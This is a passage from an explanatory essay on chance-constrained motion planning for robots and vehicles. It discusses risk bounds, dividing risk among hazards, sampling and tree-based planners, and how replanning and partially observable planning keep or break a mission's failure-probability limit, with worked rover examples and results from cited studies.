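In *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023), Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues proved that the best policy under a joint chance constraint is generally to draw one of two ordinary policies at random before the start and follow it to the end. Allowing such mixtures closes the duality gap. The same group's *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (2024) extends the approach to missions in which the robot must also reach a target.

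Schmid and colleagues also avoid Boole's inequality. Their planner adds one bit to the state, recording whether the robot has already failed, and applies the penalty λ once per failure instead of once per step. A per-step penalty can rank a riskier plan above a safer one. Suppose one plan has a 10% chance of entering a forbidden area at the first of three steps and staying there, while another has a 20% chance of entering it at the last step. The expected per-step penalties are 0.3λ and 0.2λ, so if the plans are otherwise equal, the planner selects the one that is twice as likely to fail, however large λ is.

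In one simulation in which a vehicle had to stay safe with a probability of 90%, the new method cut the average cost from 7,580 to 7,260. The reduction was larger in another simulation, from 5,822 to 4,122, but the required probability of staying safe was only 60%, a level of risk that few robot operators would accept.

The extra bit removes any reason for caution once the robot has failed. Schmid and colleagues applied the method to a fishery that must keep its stock above a critical level with a probability of 75%. Once the stock fell below that level, the policy was to catch whatever was left. The method of Ono and colleagues limited the catch for longer because each further step below the level added another penalty of λ, but near the end it deliberately crashed the stock. Schmid and colleagues call the optimal policies "controversial" for many applications. They consider the formulation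 suitable for tasks that restart many times from the same state and in which a constraint no longer matters once the system has broken it. The second condition holds for a destroyed rover but not for a drone that has strayed into a no-fly zone.

Whether an operator should accept the coin toss depends on what the 1% bound is for. The rover's risk is 1% before the toss, but 47% of the time the toss sends it on a route with a known risk of 2%. The toss differs from random weather, which every risk bound already averages over, because its result is known before the rover moves, when the planner could still choose B. A company that runs thousands of cheap delivery robots and cares only about how many it loses in a year could reasonably accept the toss to save 9.5 m per trip. The operator of a single rover has good reason to insist that the bound hold after the planner has made its random choices,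 and Ono and colleagues satisfy this by returning one policy. Minimizing expected cost gives no reason to toss the coin either, because B is always better if the penalty for failure is above 1,053 m and A is always better if it is below.

### The charge of inconsistency

Decision theorists object more fundamentally that a fixed bound doesn't express a coherent preference. In *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection*, Arzac (1974) examined investors who maximise expected wealth under a fixed limit on the probability of ruin. Such investors would reject any gain in wealth, however large, if it pushed the risk even slightly over the limit. Arzac points out that this violates two axioms of expected utility theory, the standard account of consistent choice under risk.

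One of them, the independence axiom, requires that a preference between two options stay the same when each has the same chance of being replaced by a third. The rover's team violates this axiom. Under the 1% bound, the team prefers B to A. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the rover finds an open, risk-free 100 m track to the goal, and that it needs A or B only if the track is closed. Planning on A now gives a 1% risk and a distance of 100 m, and planning on B gives a 0.05% risk and an expected distance of 110 m. Both plans meet the bound, so the planner switches to A because it is shorter, although A and B have not changed.

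An investor who cares only about expected wealth and the probability of ruin, and who accepts the axioms, must value each option at its expected wealth minus a fixed penalty times the probability of ruin. This result, which Arzac takes from the economist Harry Markowitz, is the penalty method. *Position* argues against penalties on the grounds that none can select a plan like route C. On Arzac's view, that is a reason to reject the plan, because whatever the penalty on failure, either A or B is better than C.

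In *On the consistency of risk acceptance criteria with normative theories for decision-making*, Abrahamsen and Aven (2008) reach a similar conclusion about the risk limits used in industrial safety. They show that these limits may also violate the corresponding axiom of rank-dependent utility theory, a looser alternative to expected utility.

The inconsistency can produce plans that are both longer and riskier. Suppose a rover makes three drives, each with its own 1% bound. The first is the choice between A and B. Each of the other two offers a 100 m route with a 1% risk and a 101 m route with none. The bounds force the rover onto B but let it accept a 1% risk on each later drive to save one metre, for a total of 320 m and a risk of about 2.1%. A planner with a failure penalty of 500 m instead of the bounds chooses A and the two riskless routes, for a total of 302 m and a risk of 2.0%. The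 bounded planner's choices imply a failure penalty of more than 1,053 m on the first drive and less than 100 m on the others.

A single bound on all three drives would remove this loss, because the same multiplier would then apply to a failure on any of them. With a 2.1% bound for the whole mission, the planner would find the 302 m plan. The implicit penalty on failure can still differ between missions with separate bounds.

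Bordley and Pollock (2008) make the same point about manufactured products in *A Decision Analytic Approach to Reliability-Based Design Optimization*. If one design satisfies its safety constraints with exactly the required probability and another always satisfies them but costs a penny more, a chance constraint selects the first, and the engineer may never see the second. If someone is then hurt, the company may be liable because a design costing a penny more would have prevented the injury. They recommend maximising the probability that a design meets both its constraints and an uncertain performance target, which is a form of expected utility.

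Their other complaint is that a better-informed engineer can end up with a worse result. *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (Blau, 1974) had given an example in which information has negative value under a chance constraint. The same can happen with the rover. Suppose route C's 0.9% risk comes from a 10% chance that the ground is soft, with a risk of 9% on soft ground and zero on firm ground. Without a survey, the planner takes C, at 115 m. If a free survey reveals the ground first, the planner must switch to B whenever the ground is soft, and the expected distance rises to 115.5 m. The survey cuts the risk from 0.9% to 0.01%, but the objective doesn't include that reduction, so the result with the survey scores worse.

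Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1981), in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*, called chance-constrained programming "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". *Response to "Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming"* replied that they had analyzed their own example incorrectly. A later attempt to resolve Blau's problem added a utility function to the chance-constrained model. *Response to "Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models"* objected that this produces a different problem and so does not resolve Blau's example.

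### Why operators still ask for a probability

Ono and colleagues give a practical reason for using a bound, which is that stakeholders usually want an explicit limit on the probability of failure. They write that most space missions have one. For example, NASA set minimum probabilities of safe landing for its Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity. Abrahamsen and Aven (2012) report in *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities* that Norway's petroleum regulations require operators to set acceptance criteria for the risk of major accidents.

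This reply doesn't refute the axioms, and people's stated requirements can be inconsistent. But a space agency, its contractors and the public may never agree on how many metres of driving a lost rover is worth, while they can agree on a 1% limit and later check whether the plan met it. With a penalty, they can't know how much risk the next mission will take until the planner has seen the terrain. The axioms also describe the preferences of a single decision-maker, whereas a risk bound is often an instruction from one party to another, who might otherwise choose a penalty to suit themselves.

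The objection is strongest when the bound is treated as the only concern. An operator can combine a bound with a penalty by minimising C + λr among the plans whose risk is at most Δ. Safety regulation does something similar when it requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means that operators must keep reducing a tolerable risk while the cost is proportionate. Hokstad, Vatn and colleagues (2004) discuss how Norway's offshore industry can relate its risk limits to the costs and benefits of safety measures in this way. On the three drives, a planner with a 1% bound and a failure penalty of 500 m would choose B and both riskless routes, for a total of 322 m and a risk of 0.1%. In the simulated Mars landing, adding a penalty of just 1 km of driving to the 1% bound would have brought the risk below 0.01%.

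## How does a planner keep a whole plan within its risk bound?

Dynamic programming, which the Mars landing planner used, needs a table with an entry for every state, and that table becomes too large when a vehicle's position, speed and heading all vary continuously. Planners for such vehicles usually divide the risk bound among the hazards and time steps, convert each share into a safety margin, and look for the most efficient path that keeps every margin.

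### From one bound to many margins

The standard method assumes linear motion and Gaussian disturbances. The predicted position at every step is then Gaussian too, and its spread does not depend on the route. If the controller adds K × (error) to the planned input, the covariance matrix Σ, which records the spread in every direction, changes from step to step by

Σₜ₊₁ = (A + BK) Σₜ (A + BK)ᵀ + Σ_w

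where Σ_w is the covariance of the disturbance. The planner can therefore calculate every Σ before it chooses a path. Suppose the ground adds a sideways slip with a standard deviation of 0.3 m at each step, and the controller removes a fifth of the error. The variance s² settles where s² = 0.64s² + 0.09, so the standard deviation levels off at 0.5 m. Without the correction it would reach 1.5 m after 25 steps and keep growing.

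A straight edge, such as the cliff or one side of a no-fly zone, becomes the condition hᵀx ≤ g, where h is an arrow of length one pointing towards the edge and g is the edge's position. Only the error in the direction of h matters, and its standard deviation is √(hᵀΣh). By Boole's inequality, the plan satisfies the joint chance constraint on all N conditions if

Pr(condition i fails) ≤ δᵢ for every i, with δ₁ + … + δ_N ≤ Δ

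For a Gaussian error, each of these limits is equivalent to

hᵢᵀx̄ ≤ gᵢ − z(δᵢ) × √(hᵢᵀΣhᵢ)

Here x̄ is the planned position. The term subtracted from gᵢ is the same kind of margin as in the cliff example, but each hazard at each step now has its own share of the risk.

A large error can require more steering than the vehicle has, and the Gaussian formula then fails. Ono and colleagues treat exceeding the steering limit as another hazard with its own share of the risk bound Δ. Until that happens, the real vehicle moves exactly like the model with unlimited steering, so it is at least as likely to stay safe as the model is to stay safe without exceeding the limit.

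### Dividing up the risk

Ono and Williams (2008), in *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, use the example of a racing driver to explain risk allocation. Driving close to the wall saves time at a corner but none on a straight, so a good driver accepts a narrow margin at the corner and keeps a wide one elsewhere.

Suppose a rover has to pass two hazards, with a position error of 0.5 m standard deviation at each. A metre of margin costs 10 at the first hazard, where it forces a long detour, and 1 at the second. With a total risk bound of 1%, the planner minimises

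10 × 0.5 × z(δ₁) + 1 × 0.5 × z(δ₂), with δ₁ + δ₂ = 1%

| Risk at first hazard | Risk at second hazard | Margins | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.29 m and 1.29 m | 14.17 |
| 0.9% | 0.1% | 1.18 m and 1.55 m | 13.37 |
| 0.93% | 0.07% | 1.18 m and 1.60 m | 13.36 |
| 0.99% | 0.01% | 1.17 m and 1.86 m | 13.51 |

If the two hazards start with equal shares of the risk, moving 0.1 percentage points from the second to the first saves 0.32 at the first and adds 0.04 at the second. Further moves save less and add more, until the two balance at about 0.93% for the first hazard and 0.07% for the second. This is the best division, and its total is about 6% lower than with equal shares. A rough nine-to-one split gives almost the same total.

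As long as a margin's share of the risk is below 50%, each extra bit of risk shrinks the margin by less than the one before. If the cost function is also convex and there are no obstacles to go around, the whole problem is convex, so a plan that no small change can improve is the best plan overall. Standard solvers can then choose the path and the shares together.

Ono and Williams used a simpler procedure, iterative risk allocation, which works with any planner that can handle fixed margins:

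1. Give every time step an equal share of the risk.
2. Find the best path that keeps the resulting margins.
3. Wherever the path does not touch its margin, calculate the actual risk and take back part of the unused share.
4. Divide the recovered risk equally among the steps where the path does touch its margin, so that those margins shrink.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the plan stops improving.

In step 3, the new share is α × (old share) + (1 − α) × (actual risk), with α between 0 and 1. Suppose the rover's path passes 2 m from the second hazard regardless of the margin there. The actual risk from that hazard is 0.003%, but equal shares reserve 0.5% for it. With α = 0.3, the first round cuts that share to 0.15% and raises the first hazard's to 0.85%, which reduces the first margin from 1.29 m to 1.19 m. The second round reduces it to 1.17 m, and further rounds bring it close to 1.16 m.

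No round can make the plan worse, because the old path still satisfies the new margins. But iterative risk allocation may stop short of the best plan, because it only reassigns unused risk and does not compare how much extra risk would lower the path's cost at each hazard. In the original two-hazard example, both margins raise the cost, so the lowest-cost path touches both from the start. The procedure then finds no unused risk and stops at equal shares, with a cost of 14.17.

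### A test above the sea floor

Ono and Williams tested the procedure in a simulation of an underwater vehicle that maps the sea floor. They used a motion model of a vehicle from the Monterey Bay Aquarium Research Institute and real depth data from the bay. The vehicle moved forward at 3 knots and planned its depth over 20 steps of 5 seconds, while a random disturbance with a standard deviation of 10 m affected its depth. To make the map sharper, it had to stay as close to the sea floor as possible, with at most a 5% chance of hitting the bottom during the whole run.

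They compared three methods. Ellipsoidal relaxation, an older approach, draws an ellipsoid around the predicted states that is large enough to contain the required probability, and keeps all of it clear of the sea floor. Particle control plans against a small set of randomly drawn disturbances, here 20 of them. The researchers then checked each plan with 100,000 simulated runs:

| Method | Simulated risk (bound 5%) | Average height above sea floor | Planning time |
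|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoidal relaxation | below 0.001% | 99.3 m | 1.9 s |
| Iterative risk allocation | 3.7% | 55.2 m | 4.1 s |
| Particle control | 8.5% | 51.1 m | 481.2 s |

Iterative risk allocation put most of the risk where it was useful, such as at the top of an underwater mountain. This nearly halved the height and took two more seconds to compute. Ono and Williams conclude that its plan is within 10% of the best possible height, because the particle plan was only slightly lower and exceeded the risk bound. That is plausible, but it assumes the particle plan was close to the lowest possible for its risk. The test also covers only one short stretch of sea floor.

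### Going around obstacles

The sea floor is always below the vehicle, but a path can pass a rectangular obstacle on any of four sides. The vehicle is safe if it is beyond any one of the obstacle's edges, and these alternatives make the problem non-convex. The midpoint between a safe position on the left and a safe position on the right may lie inside the obstacle, so a solver that improves a path by small changes can't move it from one side to the other.

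Ono and colleagues choose one edge for each obstacle at each step and apply the margin only to that edge. This is enough because a vehicle beyond any one edge is outside the obstacle. It is slightly conservative near a corner, where the vehicle can cross the line of the chosen edge and still miss the obstacle. Each combination of edges gives a convex problem, but even with one rectangle and ten steps there are 4¹⁰ (1,048,576) combinations.

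Branch and bound lets the planner avoid solving a separate problem for most combinations of edges. The planner chooses edges one time step at a time. After each choice, it minimizes the objective while ignoring the obstacle at steps where it has not yet chosen an edge. Removing constraints cannot raise the minimum, so the result is a lower bound on the objective value of every plan that completes those choices. If the planner already has a complete plan with a lower value, it discards all of those completions at once.

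To calculate the lower limits quickly, Ono and colleagues let every hazard use the whole of Δ at once. The resulting plan may break the overall bound, but the margins become constants, so with a linear cost the problem is a linear program, which computers solve very efficiently. The planner optimises each hazard's actual share of Δ only for complete sets of choices.

They tested this on 100 maps. On each, a vehicle crossed a square from corner to corner in ten steps, around a randomly placed square obstacle with sides 0.6 times as long. The bound was 1%, and the table shows averages:

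| Method | Simulated risk | Cost | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised shares | 0.96% | 0.666 | 54.8 s |
| Equal shares | 0.022% | 0.726 | 0.42 s |
| Particle control, 100 samples | 12.4% | 0.635 | 41.7 s |

Equal shares left 98% of the allowed risk unused but raised the cost by only 9%, because a Gaussian margin grows slowly as its share of the risk shrinks. They were also about 130 times faster to compute. This helps explain why many planners still use them. *Free Final Time Adaptive Mesh Covariance Steering via Sequential Convex Programming* (2026) plans a vehicle's path together with the spread of its possible states. It calls fixed equal shares "the standard approximation", although it notes that a planner can optimise them.

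### Deadlines and separate bounds

p-Sulu, the full planner of Ono and colleagues, also chooses when each event happens. The user lists the events, the regions the vehicle must be in at or between them, and the shortest and longest times allowed between events. Each risk bound covers a stated group of these requirements, like the separate bounds in the flight scenarios.

A second branch-and-bound search chooses the schedule. In one example, a vehicle must pass through region A and finish in region B while avoiding an obstacle. The time limits allow it to reach A at step 1, 2 or 3, but step 1 is impossible. If it reaches A at step 2, it can reach B at step 4 with a cost of 10 or at step 5 with a cost of 8. If it reaches A at step 3, the lowest possible cost is 9 even when the planner ignores B and the obstacle. The planner therefore drops that option and returns the plan with a cost of 8.

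In one simulation, a vehicle had to cross a room either through a narrow gap or around an obstacle. With a 10% risk bound, p-Sulu routed the vehicle through the gap, at a cost of 1.21. With a 1% bound, it routed the vehicle around the obstacle, at a cost of 3.64. Tightening the bound to 0.1% raised the cost only to 3.84, so most of the total increase came from the change of route.

Ono and colleagues also simulated the last 5 km of a Japanese cargo spacecraft's approach to the International Space Station. The craft had to pause at several points and finish in a 1 m box within reach of the station's robotic arm. They set a 0.5% bound on the probability of missing these goals and a separate 0.5% bound on the probability of leaving the zone where the craft's laser navigation works.

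| Approach | Missed a goal | Left the navigation zone | Change in speed required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner that ignores uncertainty | about 100% | 92% | 7.30 m/s |
| p-Sulu | 0.29% | 0.24% | 7.32 m/s |
| Predetermined path | below 0.0001% | below 0.0001% | 8.73 m/s |

The total change in speed measures fuel use. Accounting for uncertainty used almost no more fuel than ignoring it. P-Sulu saved about 12 kg of fuel on a 16,500 kg spacecraft compared with the predetermined path, but it did so by accepting the larger risks that the researchers had chosen. The predetermined path was thousands of times safer, so a space agency might reasonably prefer it near an inhabited station.

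Planning took 11 seconds for the spacecraft and between one and seven minutes for the three passenger flights. Ono and colleagues considered this acceptable before take-off but too slow during a flight. In their tests, planning time grew exponentially with the number of obstacles, but extra waypoints added little to it.

### When failures come together

Even with optimised shares, p-Sulu used only part of the allowed risk in several of these tests. It used 96% on the maps with one random obstacle, about half for the spacecraft, and just over a quarter of the no-fly-zone bound in the passenger flights. In the test above the sea floor, iterative risk allocation used 74%. Part of the allowed risk goes unused because Boole's inequality double counts failures that happen together. As with the ten cliff passes, the double counting is small when failures are independent and large when they always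 happen together.

Most vehicles fall between these cases because their errors carry over from one step to the next. Suppose a rover drives alongside a straight cliff without correcting its sideways error. The error is the sum of many small independent Gaussian slips, and its standard deviation reaches 0.5 m by the end of the drive. With a margin of 1.16 m, the rover has a 1% chance of being over the edge at that point.

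Its chance of crossing the edge at any time during the drive is 2%. From the moment the error first reaches the edge, later slips are equally likely to carry it either way, so half of all the drives that cross the line would end up beyond it. (Mathematicians call this the reflection principle.) A planner that checks a finite number of steps and adds up their risks gets a very different answer:

| Number of checks | Sum of the risks at a 1.16 m margin | Actual chance of failing a check | Margin that brings the sum down to 2% |
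|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6% | 1.2% | 1.21 m |
| 100 | 22% | 1.7% | 1.51 m |
| 1,000 | 212% | 1.9% | 1.79 m |

With a thousand checks, the sum is over a hundred times too large and exceeds 1, so it can't be a probability. The effect on the plan is smaller, since the rover stays 1.79 m from the edge when 1.16 m would be enough.

### Estimating risk from samples

Simulation avoids double counting because a run that fails at several steps still counts as one failure. Particle control uses this way of counting inside the planner. It draws a set of random disturbances and finds the controls that best meet the planner's objective while letting at most a fraction Δ of the samples fail. With 100 samples and a 1% bound, at most one sample may fail.

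The resulting plans exceeded their risk bounds in both tests above, with an average risk of 12.4% against a bound of 1% in the second. The planner fits its path to the disturbances it sampled, so the path can pass close to an obstacle wherever none of those samples causes a collision. The plan approaches the true optimum as the number of samples goes to infinity, but a finite number gives no guarantee. Adding samples soon takes too much time and memory. With 300 samples, Ono and colleagues needed 4,596 seconds for a single map, and with 1,000 the computer ran out of memory.

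Checking a finished plan with fresh samples is much easier, because the path was not fitted to them. About 10,000 simulated runs estimate a 1% risk with a standard error of a tenth of its value. A one-in-a-million risk would need about 100 million runs for the same relative accuracy. Janson, Schmerling and Pavone use such simulations to adjust the margin, replanning with a wider or narrower one until the estimated risk is close to the bound.

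Scenario planners treat samples more strictly, by avoiding a region around every sampled position of an obstacle. The number of samples then determines an upper limit on the remaining risk, which holds with a stated confidence. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment for Chance-Constrained Collision Avoidance in Uncertain Dynamic Environments*, Mustafa, de Groot and colleagues (2023) simulated a robot among six or ten pedestrians under a 5% limit on the collision probability at each step. Over four sets of 100 runs, the highest estimated probability was between 0.9% and 2.3%.

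They recovered some of this unused risk by running three planners at once, with limits of 5%, 10% and 20%. The robot followed the plan from the planner with the highest limit, provided that the plan's estimated risk was below 5%, and otherwise tried the next highest. In the simplest setting, with six pedestrians, this cut the average journey from 18.2 to 16.1 seconds and the share of runs in which the robot temporarily froze from 16% to 5%. In the hardest, with ten pedestrians who sometimes changed direction, the robot collided in 2% of runs, compared with 1% for the planner with the lowest limit and 8% for the one with the highest. Each was tested in 100 runs, so the difference between 1% and 2% is one collision. The estimated risk is the largest probability for any one pedestrian at any one step, which makes it a weak substitute for a bound on the whole plan.

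Planners also need samples for robot arms, because they plan in joint angles, where an obstacle with straight edges in the room has no simple edges. *Chance Constrained Motion Planning for High-Dimensional Robots* (Dai, Schaffert and colleagues, 2018) uses quadrature, which replaces random samples with a few deliberately chosen, weighted points. Even so, using three points per joint on a seven-joint arm requires 2,187 collision checks per waypoint, and the weighted sum only approximates the collision probability.

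Dai and colleagues start with an ordinary collision-free path and give each waypoint an equal share of the risk bound. If the estimated risk at a waypoint exceeds its share, their planner penalises the arm's position there and looks for a new path further from the obstacle. It also moves unused risk from other waypoints to the ones over their limit. Unlike iterative risk allocation, which needs a plan that already satisfies every share, this version helps to find the first such plan.

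### Growing a tree of acceptable moves

A rapidly exploring random tree (RRT) avoids both the search over edges and the large optimisation problem. The planner repeatedly picks a random point on the map, finds the nearest branch of a tree rooted at the start, and extends that branch towards the point. Once a branch reaches the goal, the planner has a path. *Chance Constrained RRT for Probabilistic Robustness to Environmental Uncertainty* (Luders, Kothari and How, 2010) introduced a chance-constrained version, CC-RRT. CC-RRT also predicts the spread of the vehicle's position along each new branch and keeps the branch only if the risk is low enough.

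This is fast enough for planning while the robot moves, since the planner only has to check each new branch. Luders and How extend the method to nonlinear motion and non-Gaussian errors in *Probabilistic Feasibility for Nonlinear Systems with Non-Gaussian Uncertainty using RRT*. But the basic algorithm limits the risk only at each time step, not over the whole path.

A tree can also enforce a bound on the whole path. Each branch has only one route back to the start, so the planner can store the total risk along it and reject any extension that takes the total above Δ. *Robust Sampling-based Motion Planning with Asymptotic Optimality Guarantees*, by Karaman, How and Luders, presents CC-RRT*, a tree planner that guarantees risk limits both at each step and along the entire path for linear Gaussian systems. Its path approaches the best acceptable one as the tree grows. With a finite planning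 time, a tree can still miss a narrow route that branch and bound would have found.

Newer planners still commonly limit risk at each step separately. For example, *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) describes a controller that tries out many random control sequences. The controller combines the risk from all obstacles but limits it separately at each time step.

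### Risk between the steps

Trees often check the risk only at the moments when the robot receives a measurement. The uncertainty is at its smallest just after a measurement and grows until the next one, so these checks can miss the most dangerous part of a move. Mazouz, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous-Time Gaussian Belief Trees for Motion Planning*, calculate the spread continuously between measurements. For each obstacle and control limit, their planner tracks a quantity h, which for an obstacle is the planned distance from its edge minus the required margin. It accepts a move if h is at least zero at the start and always satisfies

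dh/dt ≥ −h

As h gets smaller, the condition allows it to fall only more and more slowly, so it can approach zero but never become negative.

Mazouz and colleagues compared this check with the older one on four simulated maps, with 100 plans for each map and 5,000 simulated runs. The continuous planners reached the goal without a collision in 94% to 100% of runs. The older planners did so in about 65% of runs on the easiest map and 5% on the hardest. Planning usually took somewhat longer with the new check (3.5 seconds instead of 2.6 on one map), but the paths were generally better by the planner's objective. Shorter steps would also catch more of the missed risk, but planning would take considerably longer.

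In practice, the new check tests its condition only at closely spaced moments, so the certificate is exact at those moments and approximate between them. The check also still divides the risk equally among the constraints by Boole's inequality. The bound, 10% in these experiments, applies to each instant, not to the whole journey. For the rover that drifts beside the cliff, a 1% limit at every instant allows a 2% risk over the whole drive. If the rover instead corrects its errors while the ground keeps causing new ones, its total risk under the same limit rises with the length of the drive.

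## Does the bound still hold when the robot observes and replans?

A robot can break its risk bound by replanning, even if every plan it makes respects the bound. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a racing driver who has two sharp curves ahead and accepts at most a 10% risk of crashing. Both curves are safe at 70 mph, but the risk is 10% at 100 mph on the first and at 90 mph on the second.

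At the start, the fastest acceptable plan is to take the first curve at 100 mph and the second at 70, which uses all of the 10% risk bound. But if the driver survives the first curve and replans with a fresh 10% bound, the new plan is to take the second curve at 90 mph. The total risk is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%.

### A fresh allowance at every step

Many robots use receding-horizon planning, which means planning a short way ahead, carrying out the first step, and planning again from the new situation. Suppose a mission has 1,000 steps, the planner looks 25 steps ahead, and the operator wants a total risk of at most 1%. It seems reasonable to allow each plan 25/1,000 of the total, or 0.025%. But the planner may put all of that risk into the first step, which is the only step the robot carries out before replanning. If it does so every time, the risks add up to 25%. (The probability of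 at least one failure is slightly lower, at 22%, if each step carries its full risk independently.)

Huang and colleagues state the general result that replanning with a horizon of N steps can exceed the intended risk bound by a factor of N. This happens because risk allocation lets the planner divide the allowed risk unequally among steps and use it early. A planner that gave every step an equal, fixed share could replan indefinitely without exceeding the total, but it would be more conservative. The worst case also requires a risk worth taking at nearly every step, so it would not arise on a journey with only one dangerous junction.

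Ayton and Williams (2018) point out in *Vulcan* that a receding-horizon planner, which plans only a short way ahead, can satisfy a risk bound over its horizon and still have no guarantee that an acceptable plan will exist afterwards.

### Paying for risk from a budget

Huang and colleagues' planner keeps a running risk budget. At each step it looks for the plan that best meets its objective while keeping risk within the budget, counting the risk of a collision at each future step and during an emergency stop from that step. The vehicle carries out the first action, and the planner subtracts the risk of that action and of the emergency stop that might have to follow. If it then finds no plan within the remaining budget, the vehicle brakes as hard as it can. The budget always covers this stop because the planner has already subtracted its risk.

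On the racetrack, this planner would use the full 10% on the first curve and take the second at 70 mph, for a total risk of 10%.

The guarantee takes the form of an interval risk bound:

Pr(collision within the first T steps) ≤ ρ₀ + δT

where ρ₀ is the starting budget and δ is the amount the planner adds after every step. Setting δ to zero gives a fixed bound for one task, and setting ρ₀ to zero limits the average rate at which the robot takes risks. Even a tiny δ adds up. At 20 steps a second, one in a million per step allows a total risk of about 7% in an hour.

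Huang and colleagues prove this bound assuming that the vehicle starts with an acceptable plan and its probability models are correct. They also count a stationary vehicle as safe, even if another vehicle drives into it. This is reasonable in a trailer yard, where vehicles move slowly, but an emergency stop on a motorway can cause an accident.

### Trucks in a trailer yard

The first test simulated two bus-sized vehicles meeting at a T-junction, with a 1% bound on the risk of a collision. Huang and colleagues compared their planner with three others. One planned once and never replanned. A standard replanning method ignored future observations when it predicted the traffic, which they compare to driving with closed eyes. An optimistic one assumed that every future observation would be the most likely one. Each planner drove 1,000 trials:

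| Planner | Collision rate | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Plans once | 0.7% | 24.68 |
| Standard replanning | 0.1% | 24.18 |
| Optimistic replanning | 1.5% | 23.87 |
| Risk budget | 1.0% | 24.02 |

The budget planner used its whole allowance and had a slightly lower cost than the two cautious planners. The results suggest, but do not establish, that the optimistic planner's true collision rate is above 1%, since a planner with a true rate of exactly 1% would have 15 or more collisions in about 8% of such tests. Huang and colleagues attribute the standard planner's low collision rate to its being conservative in practice. The scene also contained only one risky event, so the experiment could not reproduce the racetrack problem, which needs at least two.

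In the second test, an articulated truck turned left behind another truck while a third approached, with a 70% chance of turning and a 30% chance of going straight. The bound was one in a million, which Huang and colleagues equate with roughly one collision per year of operation. The budget planner's cost was 9.6% lower than the standard planner's, and no planner collided in 1,000 trials. That result can rule out only collision rates above about 0.3%, so the claim of one in a million depends on the proof and the traffic model.

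Huang and colleagues also ran the planner on a real heavy truck, which replanned 20 times a second as it turned into an aisle. The oncoming truck and the parked trailers were virtual, for safety. The real truck stayed within its risk budget, and when the virtual truck turned, the real truck used most of the budget at the turning point. The demonstration shows that the method can run fast enough on a real vehicle, but it did not test the predictions against real drivers.

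### Planning for what the robot will observe

Besides replanning when new information arrives, a planner can prepare for it by choosing a policy, which specifies what to do after each possible observation. Santana's 2016 MIT doctoral thesis, *Dynamic execution of temporal plans with sensing actions and bounded risk*, argues that robots in safety-critical work need such conditional plans, with explicit risk bounds.

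The usual model for these problems is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It specifies the possible states of the world, the robot's possible actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the probability of each observation in each state. The robot cannot see the state directly, so it keeps a belief state and updates it by Bayes' rule after every action and observation. A chance-constrained POMDP adds a limit on the probability of failure.

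Suppose a rover can reach its goal by a 100 m shortcut across sand or by a riskless 120 m detour. The sand has a 10% chance of being soft, and soft sand has a 9% chance of trapping the rover for good. Firm sand is safe. Before choosing, the rover looks at the sand with a camera that classifies it correctly 90% of the time:

| Camera reading | Probability of this reading | Probability that the sand is soft | Risk of crossing |
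|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 82% | 1.2% | 0.11% |
| Soft | 18% | 50% | 4.5% |

Crossing regardless of the reading has a risk of 0.9%. Crossing after a "firm" reading and taking the detour after a "soft" one has a risk of 0.09% and an average distance of 103.6 m, a combination that no fixed route offers.

The risk of a policy from a given belief state onward is its execution risk. The planner can calculate it recursively:

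ER(b) = r(b, a) + (1 − r(b, a)) × Σ Pr(o) × ER(b_o)

Here b is the present belief state, a is the action the policy chooses, and r(b, a) is the probability that this action causes a failure. The sum runs over the possible observations o, where Pr(o) is the probability of each one if the action succeeds and b_o is the belief state that follows. The robot either fails now or survives and faces the average of the remaining risks. For the racing driver with a new bound at each curve, the recursion again gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1. *Bi-directional Value Learning for Risk-aware Planning Under Uncertainty* (2019) compounds risk in a similar way and calls the resulting measure time-consistent.

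### Pruning branches that are too risky

Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016) derived execution risk for POMDPs and introduced RAO*, an algorithm that finds the best policy within a risk bound. RAO* builds a tree from the current belief state that branches first into the possible actions and then into the observations that could follow each action. It explores the most promising actions first, using an optimistic estimate of future reward.

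A second estimate gives the lowest risk that a branch could have. By rearranging the recursion, the planner finds the highest risk that a branch can carry without breaking the overall bound:

largest ER(b_o) = [(Δ − r) / (1 − r) − lowest possible contribution of the other branches] / Pr(o)

If even the optimistic risk estimate exceeds this limit, the planner can discard the branch without exploring it further. Looking at the sand carries no risk, so r is zero. The rover could take the detour after a "firm" reading, so that branch's contribution is also zero. With an overall bound of 0.5%, the limit after a "soft" reading is 0.5%/0.18, or 2.8%. Crossing would carry a risk of 4.5%, so the planner discards it. With an overall bound of 1%, the limit is 5.6%, and crossing remains an option.

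The test can miss combinations of branches that are too risky together. With a bound of 0.85%, crossing passes the test after either reading, but a policy that crosses whichever reading it gets has a risk of 0.9%. *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (2022) criticizes RAO* for this problem, noting that an action can survive the pruning and still violate the chance constraint. The planner therefore has to check the whole policy.

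That check is reliable only if the search finishes. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (2018) gives an example in which RAO* stops with one state unexplored and treats the risk from that state as zero. The policy it selects has a 75% risk, above the bound of about 67%. The paper's alternative, RAMCP, simulates many possible futures at each decision, builds a tree from them, and uses a linear program to choose a probability for each action.

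Santana and colleagues demonstrated RAO* on two problems, restoring a power supply and planning for autonomous science agents. *Risk-Aware Reasoning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) uses RAO* for the high-level decisions of a self-driving car, but notes that the basic framework cannot represent how long an action lasts. Ayton and Williams later compared the running time of RAO* with that of their own algorithm, and their test also shows how quickly the search grows.

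### Why the best policy is hard to find

Suppose the rover's camera can return a hundred different readings, each with its own probability. For each reading, crossing would save some distance on average and add some risk. The planner must choose the readings after which the rover crosses, maximizing the total saving while keeping the total risk within the bound. This is the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that fits a weight limit. It is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly.

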